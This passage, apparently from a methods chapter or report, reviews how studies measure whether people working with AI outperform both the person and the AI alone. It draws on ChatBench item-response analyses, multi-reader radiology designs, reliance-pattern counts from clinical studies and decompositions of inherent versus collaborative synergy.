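Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between people and 20 points between cases. With 69 people and three cases, the standard error is 11.6 points. Doubling the number of people leaves it at 11.6, while using 60 cases instead of three reduces it to 2.8.

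Some experiments account for variation among patients but not among the people using the AI. In *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), three physicians who were not radiologists looked for fractures in 116 patients' X-rays, with and without help from an AI model. The researchers resampled the patients but kept the same three physicians, and they acknowledge that their results are conditional on those readers. Another physician might use the AI quite differently.

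Whether a result carries over to other questions can also depend on the task. When *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* treated the questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment as a sample from a larger set, synergy remained on two tasks but was no longer clear on a third, which had only 20 questions.

Radiologists have an established design for this problem, the *multi-reader multi-case study*. Several doctors, called readers, each interpret many patients' images under the conditions being compared. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* gives typical sizes of 4 to 10 radiologists, with 25 to 100 patients with the disease and 25 to 100 without it. It also names two standard methods of analysis, Obuchowski–Rockette and Gallas, which account for variation among both readers and patients, so the conclusions can extend to other readers and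 patients.

In a *fully crossed* study, every reader interprets every patient's images under every condition. A *split-plot* study reduces the work by giving each group of readers a different set of patients' images. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* explains that researchers show the images in random order to reduce the effects of learning, and often leave a washout period of at least a month between readings. According to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, the US Food and Drug Administration often recommends multi-reader multi-case studies for testing new medical technology. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes their use for AI products that assist doctors.

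Such a study also needs the AI's own score on the same patients to measure synergy as well as augmentation. The same design would suit the inventory game. Baek and colleagues tested their automatic methods on 200 real fashion products. Giving each participant a few of these at random would show whether the gains extend beyond one swimsuit, one blazer and one pair of trousers.

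## Estimating each person's ability alone and with AI

A person's raw score depends on ability, but also on luck and on which cases they got. Exam boards have a similar problem when students take different versions of a test. According to Livingston's *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* (2020), many large testing programs build and score their tests using *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate people's abilities and questions' difficulties together from the record of who answered which question correctly. Someone who gets two out of three hard questions right therefore gets a higher ability estimate than someone who gets two out of three easy ones right.

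In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann applied this method to people working alone and with an AI. They wanted to know whether working well with an AI is a different skill from working well alone, and whether people do more than adopt the AI's answers.

### How item response theory works

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each person one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty. Both numbers are on the same scale, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

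chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +1 | 73% |
| +2 | 88% |

A question's difficulty is the ability level at which a person has a 50% chance of answering it correctly (*Mathematical Ability and Socio-Economic Background*).

The unit of the scale is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 73% chance means odds of 2.7 to 1 and log-odds of about 1. In the model, the log-odds of a right answer equal ability minus difficulty, a form that *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* also gives. One more unit of ability always adds 1 to the log-odds, but it raises a 50% chance by 23 percentage points and an 88% chance by only 7.

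More elaborate models add other numbers for each question (Iowa Reading Research Center, 2020). *Discrimination* measures how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. A guessing parameter accounts for the 25% chance that someone with no idea guesses correctly on a four-option multiple-choice question. The Rasch model lets that chance fall toward zero.

### A model with two abilities

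Riedl and Weidmann extend the Rasch model by giving each person two abilities. *Solo ability*, θ, applies when the person works alone, and *collaborative ability*, κ, applies when the person works with an AI. Each question also has two numbers: its difficulty for people working alone, β, and the change in that difficulty when they have an AI, γ. For person i and question j:

chance of a right answer alone = logit⁻¹(θ_i − β_j)

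chance of a right answer with AI = logit⁻¹(κ_i − (β_j + γ_j))

Here logit⁻¹ stands for the Rasch formula, which turns log-odds into a probability. Suppose a person has a solo ability of 0 and a collaborative ability of 1, and a question has a difficulty of 1 that falls to 0.5 when an AI is available. Alone, the person has a 27% chance of answering correctly, because the log-odds are 0 − 1 = −1. With the AI, the log-odds are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the chance is 62%.

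The difference κ_i − θ_i, which the researchers call the boost, measures augmentation. It can't establish synergy by itself, because κ_i includes whatever the AI contributes. Someone who copied a strong AI on every question would have a high κ_i without adding anything. The researchers also define "synergy" broadly, as any gain from the joint process. This includes gains from judging well when to rely on the AI, which a stricter definition might leave out.

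Letting questions differ in discrimination did not clearly improve the model's predictions. The model has no guessing parameter, although all the questions were multiple choice.

### What three answers can say about a person

Riedl and Weidmann's main analysis estimates each person's solo ability from only about three answers. Taken at face value, three right answers would imply unlimited ability, because no finite ability makes a right answer certain. *Partial pooling* avoids such extremes by estimating how much people differ overall and pulling each person's estimate toward the average, more strongly when there is less information about that person.

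A tutorial from Stan, a statistical software project, illustrates this with 18 baseball players' first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits, an average of .400, while the 18 players together averaged .265. Partial pooling lowered Clemente's estimate to .283, because much of a lead over so few at-bats could be luck. In the tutorial's data for the rest of the season, 14 of the 18 players had averages closer to their pooled estimate than to their raw early average. Clemente, who hit .346, was one of the exceptions.

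Pooling can therefore improve the estimates for a group overall and still give a quite wrong estimate for one member. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, the typical standard error of one person's solo ability was 0.91, slightly more than the standard deviation of 0.85 between people. So their conclusions are about the whole group, not any one person's rank. They cover, for example, how widely abilities vary and how closely ability alone is related to ability with AI.

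They also report that none of the 667 people had a clearly negative boost. But each person gave few answers and the average boost was positive, so if the AI harmed a few people, pooling would make them hard to detect.

### The ChatBench experiment

The data come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which turned 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of language models, into conversations between people and a chatbot. The questions covered mathematics (elementary, high-school and college), physics, and moral judgments. Participants in the United States earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

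Each participant answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, a leading model from OpenAI at the time, or to Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Some participants had to answer each of the nine questions themselves before opening the chat, and others could start chatting right away. Everyone had to send at least one message per question, and nobody could paste in the question's text.

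Riedl and Weidmann analyzed 11,008 answers from 667 people. Working alone, people scored 55.5%, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and individual ability, they estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. The intervals around the two estimates overlap. The 2025 version of *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* gave larger estimates of 29 and 23 points.

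The solo questions always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected these comparisons. In the second phase, some participants again answered alone, on different questions, before seeing the AI's answers. They did slightly worse than in the first phase, which suggests fatigue. The order of the phases therefore probably made the gains look a little too small.

### The AI's own score depends on the format

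The gains of 24 and 16 points are augmentation. Whether there was also synergy depends on how well the AI does alone, which Chang and colleagues measured in more than one way. In the *letter-only* format, the model had to reply with just A, B, C or D. In the *free-text* format, it received the question and could answer in any form, including working through the problem before choosing. They ran each format 50 times per question.

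The scores of 71% and 39% match the letter-only format. The averages below weight the published results for each subject by the number of questions, so the solo scores differ slightly from 55.5%.

| | People alone | People with AI | AI alone, letter only | AI alone, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 78% | 71% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 69% (straight to chat), 73% (answered first) | 39% | 64% |

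With GPT-4o, CE is about +7 points against the letter-only score and −9 against the free-text score. The free-text score is the fairer benchmark because a chatbot can normally write out its reasoning. Chang and colleagues introduced the free-text format for that reason and found that it predicted people's accuracy with AI much better than the letter-only format did. By this benchmark, people working with GPT-4o showed no synergy on average.

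People working with Llama beat both benchmarks, by roughly 5 to 9 points in the free-text comparison. But most of their lead over Llama came from the moral questions, where Llama alone scored 49%, people alone 79%, and people with Llama 72 to 74%. If people had answered the moral questions alone and Llama had answered all the others alone, the average score would have been about 70%, which is about as good as when people and Llama worked together on everything.

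The shortfall with GPT-4o came largely from the conversations. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person answered wrongly even though GPT-4o had answered the same question correctly in all 50 free-text runs. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, and a wrong answer or no clear answer in the rest. Most of these people had not opened with a near-exact version of the question, and they often left out information the model needed.

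The ban on pasting may have contributed to this, since a person who pasted the whole question would probably have come closer to 87%. The ban was a reasonable choice, because Chang and colleagues wanted to imitate someone who has a question in mind and must put it into words.

Both models date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. A current model would make far fewer errors on questions like these, so people would have fewer to correct, but they could still lose points by asking incomplete questions or rejecting good answers. These data are therefore a poor guide to the size of CE today.

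### How different are the two abilities?

To test whether people have two separate abilities, Riedl and Weidmann compared their model with one that gives each person a single ability. They measured how well each model predicted answers not used to fit it. The model with two abilities did better by 50.9 on a logarithmic scale, about five times the standard error. But a second ability could improve predictions even if it were only a compressed copy of the first, so the correlation between the two is more informative.

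The correlation between solo and collaborative ability was 0.34 in the main analysis (95% credible interval 0.15 to 0.54) and 0.64 among people who answered six questions alone (0.48 to 0.79). The second estimate is more reliable because it uses twice as many solo questions per person. In this group, the correlation between solo abilities in the two solo phases was 0.82 (0.61 to 0.98). People who do well alone therefore tend to do well with AI, but this relationship is weaker than the one between their two solo phases.

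A correlation of 0.64 means that solo ability accounts for about 41% of the variation in collaborative ability. At the upper end of the interval it would account for 62%, so at least 38% of the variation comes from something else. This matters when choosing staff to work with an AI, since the person who makes the best decisions alone is not always the one who makes the best decisions with an AI.

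### The 59% narrowing of the skill gap

People also differed less in ability with the AI than without it. The variance fell from 1.39 for solo ability to 0.58 for collaborative ability, which the researchers report as a 59% narrowing of the skill gap. Because variance is in squared units, the standard deviation is closer to what most people mean by a gap. It fell from 1.18 to 0.76, or about 35%.

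The gap between people narrows with AI partly because those who already answer most questions correctly have little room to improve on the test. The narrowing is also consistent with people adopting the AI's answers, since the gap would disappear if everyone copied the same AI.

A further model, which includes the AI's free-text accuracy on each question, gives similar results. One unit of solo ability added 1 to the log-odds of a right answer when people worked alone, but only 0.46 when they had an AI.

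### Perspective-taking

Riedl and Weidmann suspected that people who work well with an AI are good at *theory of mind*, or reasoning about what someone else knows and intends. Earlier research had found that this skill predicts how well people work in human teams. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated each person's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind, such as giving the AI background information, asking it to check an approach, or pointing out a mistake.

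People with higher ratings did better with the AI. Ratings were more strongly associated with accuracy with the AI than without it, by 0.65 on the log-odds scale (0.02 to 1.26). The association with solo accuracy was 0.40 (−0.16 to 0.99), so the data don't rule out a link with solo ability too. When the ratings excluded signs such as greetings and thanks, the difference between the two associations was larger, at 1.53 (0.48 to 2.57).

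The perspective-taking ratings also predicted the quality of the AI's responses, while solo ability did not. People whose messages on other questions showed more perspective-taking received better responses. Individuals also tended to receive better responses on questions where their messages showed more perspective-taking than usual, which a fixed trait such as experience with chatbots could not explain.

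A simpler explanation is that clear, complete messages receive higher ratings and better answers, whether or not the writer thought about what the AI knew. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the number and length of messages, spelling, and several other features, but they acknowledge that they cannot establish cause and effect. The same language model rated both the messages and the responses, so the two ratings may share its biases.

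Perspective-taking is hard to judge from a few messages. When people rated 120 of the conversations, agreement between individual raters was only 0.13, where 1 would be perfect. Averaging the ratings from about five people per conversation gave much more consistent results.

### Did people do more than adopt the AI's answers?

If people only adopted the AI's answers, they should gain nothing on questions that the AI cannot solve. Riedl and Weidmann counted a question as unsolvable if the AI's letter-only accuracy was 50% or less. On these questions, having the AI still raised people's log-odds of a right answer by 0.80 (0.59 to 1.01), enough to take someone from a 50% chance to 69%. The rise on solvable questions was 1.40.

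This test's "unsolvable" label is unreliable. GPT-4o answered 49% of the high-school mathematics questions correctly in the letter-only format and 85% in free text, so it must have been able to solve many of the "unsolvable" questions when it could work through them, as it could in the chat. People could have done better on those questions by adopting its answer.

Chang and colleagues applied a stricter standard, looking only at questions that the model answered correctly in less than 10% of free-text runs. Among the conversations about these questions that ended in a right answer, the model had given the person that answer in 49% with GPT-4o and 43% with Llama. Some people's messages may have helped the model find an answer that it rarely found alone. In the other conversations, people chose the right answer without getting it from the model, though some may have known it already or guessed.

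The percentages cover only successful conversations, so they don't show how often people overcame a failure by the AI. Most improvements probably came from the AI's answer. In a pilot of the experiment, people changed a wrong answer to a right one 66 times, and 63 of the new answers matched the AI's.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that people's gains on solvable and unsolvable questions had a correlation of 0.80 (0.53 to 0.96). They interpret this as evidence of a single skill of questioning and checking the AI, which works whether or not the AI knows the answer. But the faulty label weakens this test too. If the AI often gave right answers in the chat to supposedly unsolvable questions, people who readily adopted its answers would gain on both kinds.

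#### The information decomposition

Another test, which does not use the ability model, covers 3,038 answers by 343 people who answered each question themselves before opening the chat. For each one, the researchers recorded whether the person's first answer was right, whether the AI could solve the question, and whether the final answer was right.

A *partial information decomposition* measures how much the first two facts help to predict the third. It divides that information into what only the person's first answer provides, what only the AI's correctness provides, what either one provides, and what is available only from both together, which is called synergistic information. For example, if a hallway light has a switch at each end, you can work out whether the light is on from the positions of both switches, but knowing only one position doesn't help you predict it.

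The synergistic part was positive and made up a larger share of the information on harder questions. But the researchers point out that it would also be positive if people switched between their own answer and the AI's without any idea which was right. They therefore examined the 1,395 answers for which only the person or only the AI was right at first.

Someone who follows the AI 60% of the time, regardless of who is right, will adopt 60% of the AI's right answers and keep 40% of their own right answers, so the two rates add up to 1. In the data they added up to 1.47 (1.42 to 1.53), so people were considerably better than chance at telling which answer was right. A more cautious calculation reduced the excess over 1 only slightly, to 0.44 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for Llama.

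This is good evidence that people relied on the AI selectively, but it does not show that they found answers neither partner had. The AI's correctness is again measured in the letter-only format, so the AI may have agreed with the person in some cases counted as disagreements. The person had no choice to make in those cases, so the excess may be overestimated.

#### Questions that both partners would probably get wrong

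The best evidence for synergy comes from the free-text scores, which avoid the faulty label. For each person and question, Riedl and Weidmann estimated the chance of a right answer from the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI. They then selected the person-question pairs in which the person and the AI each had less than a 50% chance alone.

On these, people with AI were right 4.6 percentage points more often than if they had always followed the more accurate partner (0.9 to 8.1). This comparison sets a separate benchmark for every person and question, which is stricter than comparing overall averages. If a person has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly and the AI has a 40% chance, the person with AI must be right more than 40% of the time to show synergy.

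The researchers also calculated a ceiling for the accuracy people could achieve by choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Someone who always chose the right answer when either partner had it would fail only when both were wrong. In the example, one partner is wrong 70% of the time and the other 60%, so both are wrong 70% × 60% = 42% of the time and the ceiling is 58%. After removing the part of collaborative skill related to solo ability, the researchers found that people one standard deviation above average in the remaining skill exceeded the ceiling by 7.0 points (0.2 to 13.5).

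If that result is right, some people and AIs together reached answers that neither would have produced alone. However, the lower end of the interval is barely above zero, and the ceiling assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. The ceiling also allows the AI only one attempt, while someone in a chat can ask again. All the figures depend on the statistical model, because nobody in this part of the data answered the same question both alone and with the AI.

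The gain also does not extend to the whole test. Over all questions, people with GPT-4o scored 78% and GPT-4o alone scored 87% in free text, so always following the more accurate partner would have been better. Collaborative skill helped more on questions that the AI tended to get right. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that this skill cannot consist mainly of correcting the AI's mistakes.

### One-way advice as a contrast

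To check that their method doesn't find synergy in every dataset, Riedl and Weidmann re-analyzed an experiment in which people could see an AI's advice but could not talk to it. In that experiment, published in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to classify 50 book reviews or 50 beer reviews as positive or negative, or to answer 20 questions from a law-school admission test. The re-analysis covers 1,621 people.

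Some participants worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation. After each question, everyone learned whether they were right. Bansal and colleagues chose the questions so that the AI would be about as accurate as the average person. For the reviews, they also paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by always copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

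| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Law-school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| CE | +3.5 | +4.9 | +4.3 |
| Change from people alone when the AI was right | +6.3 | +11.3 | +24.7 |
| Change from people alone when the AI was wrong | −10.9 | −13.2 | −14.2 |

People with AI beat both averages on all three tasks, but they did worse than people working alone on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong. They gained by following the AI when it was right, and these gains were larger than the losses because the AI was right most of the time. With a less accurate AI, the same behavior could have produced a negative CE.

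People used some judgment about when to follow the AI, since always copying it would have given a CE of zero at best. Riedl and Weidmann compared the results with a hypothetical team that always takes the AI's right answers and otherwise does as well as people alone. People achieved 38% of that team's gain on book reviews, 36% on beer reviews and 21% on the law-school questions.

Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they were about as accurate as when they saw only the AI's confidence.

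Matching the AI to the average person also lets selection contribute most to CE. On the beer reviews, people's solo scores had a standard deviation of about 9 points. If those scores roughly followed a bell curve, the benchmark gap would be about 2.5 points, or half of the CE of 4.9, leaving an average individual-level effect of about 2.4 points.

Riedl and Weidmann found that people differed widely in how readily they deferred to the AI. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, these differences were nearly as large as the differences in judgment. Someone's score with this AI might therefore be a poor predictor of how well they would do with one that makes more mistakes.

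The researchers contrast these losses with the gains on "unsolvable" questions in the chat data, and infer that conversation adds something that one-way advice does not. But the comparison is uneven, because an AI error in the advice experiment meant that people saw a wrong answer, while in the chats the AI could give a right answer to a question it had failed in the letter-only format. The tasks and AI systems also differed. A much better test would randomly assign people to either a conversation or fixed advice, using the same questions and the same model.

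The synergy on book and beer reviews would probably hold on new questions of the same kind, but the law-school result may not. The estimated advantage over the better of people and AI was 3.6 points for book reviews (1.0 to 6.6), 4.8 for beer reviews (1.0 to 7.2) and 4.2 for the law-school questions (−2.1 to 9.9). The law-school estimate is about as large as the other two, but it is based on 20 questions, only seven of which the AI got wrong.

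## Choosing the better answer or producing a new one

A person can beat both their own solo score and the AI's just by choosing the better of their two answers. Suppose a doctor and an AI each diagnose the same ten patients, and each gets six right. Both are right about four patients, only the doctor is right about two, only the AI is right about two, and both are wrong about two. If the doctor then sees the AI's diagnoses and picks the right one whenever they differ, the doctor scores eight. CE_i is 20 percentage points, but every final diagnosis was already the doctor's or the AI's, so the two patients both got wrong are still misdiagnosed.

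A person can beat their own benchmark by choosing between their answer and the AI's, even if none of their final answers is better than both. Similarly, the selection effect means a group can beat both averages even if nobody in it beats their own benchmark. A researcher can work out how much of a gain comes from choosing by comparing how the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI did on each case.

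### Inherent and collaborative synergy

Hemmer and colleagues divide synergy into an *inherent* part, which comes from using the better of the two partners' answers on each case, and a *collaborative* part, which comes from producing a better answer than either partner gives alone.

They work with errors instead of scores. For each case, l_H is the person's error alone, l_AI is the AI's error alone, and l_I is the error of the person with the AI. On a right-or-wrong question, an error is 0 or 1. For a price estimate, it is the distance from the true price. L_H, L_AI and L_I are the averages over all cases. Because lower errors are better, the formula for CE becomes:

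CE = min(L_H, L_AI) − L_I

CE can be at most min(L_H, L_AI), the better partner's average error, because nobody can make fewer than zero errors. If the AI is the better partner overall, this potential has two parts:

inherent potential = average of max(0, l_AI − l_H)

collaborative potential = average of min(l_H, l_AI)

Inherent potential is the error that would be avoided by using the person's answer wherever it is better than the AI's. Collaborative potential is the error that would remain. If the person is the better partner overall, l_H and l_AI swap places in the first formula. In the 25-case illustration, the AI makes 13 errors, of which 8 are inherent potential and 5 are collaborative potential.

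People realize collaborative potential only when they reach an answer that neither partner had. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who diagnoses a malignant tumor while the AI finds no tumor. The radiologist may recognize that the tumor is benign after considering the patient's history alongside the regions of the scan that led to the AI's answer.

The gain that people actually achieve divides in the same way. When the AI is better overall, Hemmer and colleagues' definitions are equivalent to these formulas for each case:

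inherent effect = max(0, l_AI − max(l_H, l_I))

collaborative effect = (l_AI − l_I) − inherent effect

The averages of the two effects add up to CE. In the illustration, the AI alone makes 13 errors and people working with it make 9, so CE is 4 cases. Of the 8 cases where they were right alone and the AI was wrong, they keep their right answer in 3, so the inherent effect is 3. They also solve 3 of the 5 cases that neither they nor the AI solved alone, but get 2 cases wrong that the AI had right, so the collaborative effect is 3 − 2 = 1.

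Those 2 spoiled cases make the collaborative effect hard to interpret. Someone who rejects the AI's right answer in favor of their own wrong one has chosen badly, but the formula subtracts that case from the collaborative part. A negative collaborative effect therefore doesn't show that people failed to find new answers, because they may have found some but made even more bad choices.

### The house-price and picture experiments

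Hemmer and colleagues tested two ways to increase the inherent potential. In one experiment, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw an AI's estimates, and then gave a final estimate. The AI used each house's location, floor area, and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some participants had only this information, while others also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI did not have.

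In the other experiment, 144 people identified the objects in 15 distorted pictures. Some had advice from an ordinary image classifier, and others had advice from a "complementary" classifier trained to do well on pictures that people find difficult. The researchers chose the pictures so that both classifiers would be wrong equally often, but on different pictures.

| | Houses, no photo | Houses, photo | Pictures, ordinary AI | Pictures, complementary AI |
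|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of people alone | $251,282 | $200,510 | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Error of AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Error of people with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 | 24.7% | 14.6% |
| CE | +$2,985 | +$15,071 | +1.9 points | +12.1 points |
| Inherent effect | +$14,468 | +$27,860 | +3.7 points | +22.0 points |
| Collaborative effect | −$11,483 | −$12,789 | −1.8 points | −9.9 points |
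| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 | 6.4 points | 24.8 points |
| Inherent potential realized | 34% | 45% | 58% | 89% |

CE was positive in all four conditions, though it was not statistically significant without the photograph. The inherent effect accounts for all of these gains, because the collaborative effect was negative in every condition. With either the photograph or the complementary classifier, people had more cases on which they could improve on the AI, and they used a larger share of those opportunities.

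With the complementary classifier, the person and the AI were both wrong on only 1.9% of answers, so finding new answers could have added at most 1.9 points. For the collaborative effect to be −9.9 points, people must have replaced a right answer from the AI with a wrong one in roughly 10 to 12% of all their answers, so the negative effect mostly reflects bad choices.

A few results suggested that people did more than choose between their own answer and the AI's. On three of the houses, people's average error with the AI was smaller than both the AI's error and their average error alone. But a price estimate can beat both partners' estimates without any new insight. If a house is worth $700,000, the person estimates $600,000 and the AI estimates $800,000, splitting the difference gives exactly the right price. Under the formulas, this counts as collaborative, even though it takes only simple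 averaging.

These results are also population-level effects. The two parts of the potential add up to exactly the AI's error in every condition, which implies that Hemmer and colleagues used the AI as the benchmark for every participant, including any who did better than the AI alone. Judging by their published statistics, people's solo error rates on the pictures had a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the rates roughly followed a bell curve, the benchmark gap would be about 2.5 points, which is more than the CE with the ordinary classifier. Part of that gap is probably luck, since 15 pictures are a short test. The gap is far too small to explain the 12.1 points with the complementary classifier.

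### The eight reliance patterns

For questions with two possible answers, researchers can count good and bad choices directly. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) use the eight possible reliance patterns to derive conditions for synergy. They write each pattern as three digits, which show whether the person's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). In pattern 011, for example, a person starts with the wrong answer, sees the AI's right one and adopts it.

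The last two columns below give the counts from two of the studies they analyzed. In one, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colon growths from 504 video clips. In the other, medical professionals judged bleeding risk from short videos of the bowel.

| Pattern | Name | Colon growths | Bleeding risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | detrimental reliance | 1,126 | 363 |
| 001 | beneficial under-reliance | 245 | 4 |
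| 010 | detrimental self-reliance | 251 | 649 |
| 011 | beneficial over-reliance | 827 | 376 |
| 100 | detrimental over-reliance | 540 | 75 |
| 101 | beneficial self-reliance | 954 | 410 |
| 110 | detrimental under-reliance | 173 | 53 |
| 111 | beneficial reliance | 6,464 | 3,219 |

Synergy means that the final decisions are right more often than the AI's advice and more often than the first judgments. To compare the final decisions with the AI's advice, we can ignore the patterns in which both are right or both are wrong. What remains is:

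right final decisions − right AI answers = (101 − 010) + (001 − 110)

The comparison with the first judgments works the same way:

right final decisions − right first judgments = (011 − 100) + (001 − 110)

Campagner and colleagues prove, in their most general theorem, that there is synergy exactly when both results are positive. The first bracket in each line covers cases where the person and the AI disagreed, and the second covers cases where they agreed and the person then reversed the shared answer.

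The conditions become simpler if people always keep an answer that both partners agree on. The patterns 001 and 110 then never occur, and synergy requires two things:

- *Human Correction* (101 > 010) means that when people overrule the AI, they are right more often than wrong.
- *Algorithmic Correction* (011 > 100) means that when people give up their own answer for the AI's, they are right more often than wrong.

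Both are necessary, and together they are sufficient. They are still sufficient if people sometimes reverse agreed answers, as long as these reversals correct at least as many errors as they cause.

When one partner is more accurate overall, only the harder of the two conditions needs checking. Overruling the stronger partner must correct more errors than it introduces. If the AI is better, it must be right in most disagreements. Suppose it is right in 70 out of 100. Someone who overrules it 40 times and is right in 25 of those 40 passes this first test. They also pass the second, because in the 60 cases where they followed the AI, their own answer was right at most 5 times.

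These results follow from counting right and wrong answers, so they hold for any set of yes-or-no decisions. They show which mistakes cancel a gain, but not how a person recognizes a wrong answer.

They also show that a common standard for using AI well is not enough. Researchers often call it *appropriate reliance* when people accept the AI's right advice and reject its wrong advice. Campagner and colleagues define it as accepting right advice more often than rejecting it (011 > 010), and keeping a right first judgment more often than abandoning it (101 > 100). Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 disagreements and the person is right in the other 10. A person who accepts the AI's answer in 50 of the 90 and keeps their own in 8 of the 10 meets both conditions. They get 58 disagreements right, but would have got 90 right by always following the AI.

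### Seven clinical studies

In the study of colon growths, the doctors' first judgments were right 77% of the time, the AI 73%, and the final decisions 80%. Doctors who overruled the AI were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. Doctors who switched to the AI's answer were right 827 times and wrong 540 times. Both conditions held, and there was synergy.

The endoscopists reversed an agreed answer 418 times, so the simplest theorem doesn't apply. The version that allows reversals does apply, because 245 of them corrected an error and 173 caused one. Compared with the first judgments, the final decisions gained 827 − 540 = 287 right answers from disagreements and 245 − 173 = 72 from reversals. The total gain of 359 is 3.4% of all decisions, and about four fifths of it came from choosing well between two different answers.

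Hemmer and colleagues' formulas would describe the same data differently. Because the person is the better partner here, the inherent effect is the 827 cases in which doctors adopted the AI's correction, or 7.8 points. The collaborative effect is 245 − 540 − 173 = −468 cases, or −4.4 points. Doctors corrected 245 errors that they and the AI had both made, but the effect is still negative because it subtracts the 540 cases in which they wrongly adopted the AI's answer.

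In the bleeding-risk study, the doctors' first judgments were right 73% of the time, the AI 83%, and the final decisions 78%. When doctors adopted the AI's answer, they were right 376 times and wrong 75 times. When they overruled it, they were right 410 times and wrong 649 times. Human Correction failed, so there was augmentation without synergy. The doctors could tell somewhat which answer was right, but not well enough to outperform an AI that was right in two thirds of the disagreements. In those cases, they kept 85% of their own right answers and 63% of their wrong ones.

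Across all seven studies, Campagner and colleagues found synergy in three. The percentages below come from their published counts.

| Study | First judgment | AI | Final decision | CE (points) | Disagreements in which the AI was right | Disagreements in which people kept their judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | −3.0 | 56% | 87% |
| Heart traces | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | −3.6 | 68% | 68% |
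| Bleeding risk | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | −5.6 | 68% | 70% |
| Bowel inflammation | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | −0.5 | 57% | 74% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | +1.6 | 45% | 73% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | +9.4 | 48% | 56% |
| Colon growths | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | +3.4 | 42% | 47% |

Synergy appeared only where people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. Campagner and colleagues describe the other four studies as a "dominance trap", in which people rely so heavily on a strong AI that they stop correcting it. The last two columns suggest instead that doctors in those studies lost accuracy mainly by rejecting good advice. They kept their own judgment in 68 to 87% of disagreements, although the AI was right in most of them.

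The ulcerative colitis study is an exception to the pattern of gains from choosing the better answer. Doctors rejected the AI's correct advice about twice as often as they accepted it (345 times versus 174). They therefore fell short of appropriate reliance, but they still achieved synergy. Compared with their first judgments, they gained 33 correct answers by resolving disagreements with the AI and 37 by reversing answers on which they and the AI had agreed.

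On a yes-or-no question, the only alternative to a shared wrong answer is the right one, so those reversals don't necessarily show that the partners produced a new answer together. All seven studies also asked for a first judgment before showing the advice, so some of the reversals may come just from looking at the case again.

The spinal X-ray study showed the largest gain but had the least evidence. When doctors and the AI initially agreed, the doctors changed 16 right answers to wrong ones and only 10 wrong answers to right ones. They still gained overall because they settled 83 of 97 disagreements correctly. But the 288 decisions covered only twelve images, so a few unusual images could have had a large effect. In five of the seven studies, including the one on ulcerative colitis, the researchers simulated the AI's advice. The other two, on spinal X-rays and colon growths, used real AI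 systems.

#### Pooled counts can hide a selection effect

Campagner and colleagues pool the decisions of all the doctors in each study, so these results are again population-level. Both conditions can hold for the pooled counts even when neither partner corrects the other in any one person's decisions. Suppose two doctors, who score 60 and 80 alone, each judge 100 cases with an AI that scores 70. The weaker doctor always follows the AI and the stronger one always ignores it.

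| Pattern | Weaker doctor | Stronger doctor | Both doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 (rightly overruled the AI) | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 010 (wrongly overruled the AI) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 011 (rightly followed the AI) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 100 (wrongly followed the AI) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the pooled counts, both kinds of correction succeed more often than they fail, by 20 to 10, and CE is +5. The weaker doctor never overrules the AI and the stronger one never follows it, so neither meets both conditions or beats their own benchmark.

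For the colon growths, the benchmark gap depends on how much the 21 endoscopists differed. If their solo accuracy roughly followed a bell curve, the gap would account for 0.6 points of the 3.4-point CE with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 2.3 points with a standard deviation of 10. A separate table for each endoscopist would show the actual gap, and about 500 decisions per person should make those tables informative.

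### Why no fixed rule for choosing is safe

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no simple rule for settling disagreements between a person and an AI, such as siding with whichever is more confident, is safe on every task. Such a rule might still help people choose better.

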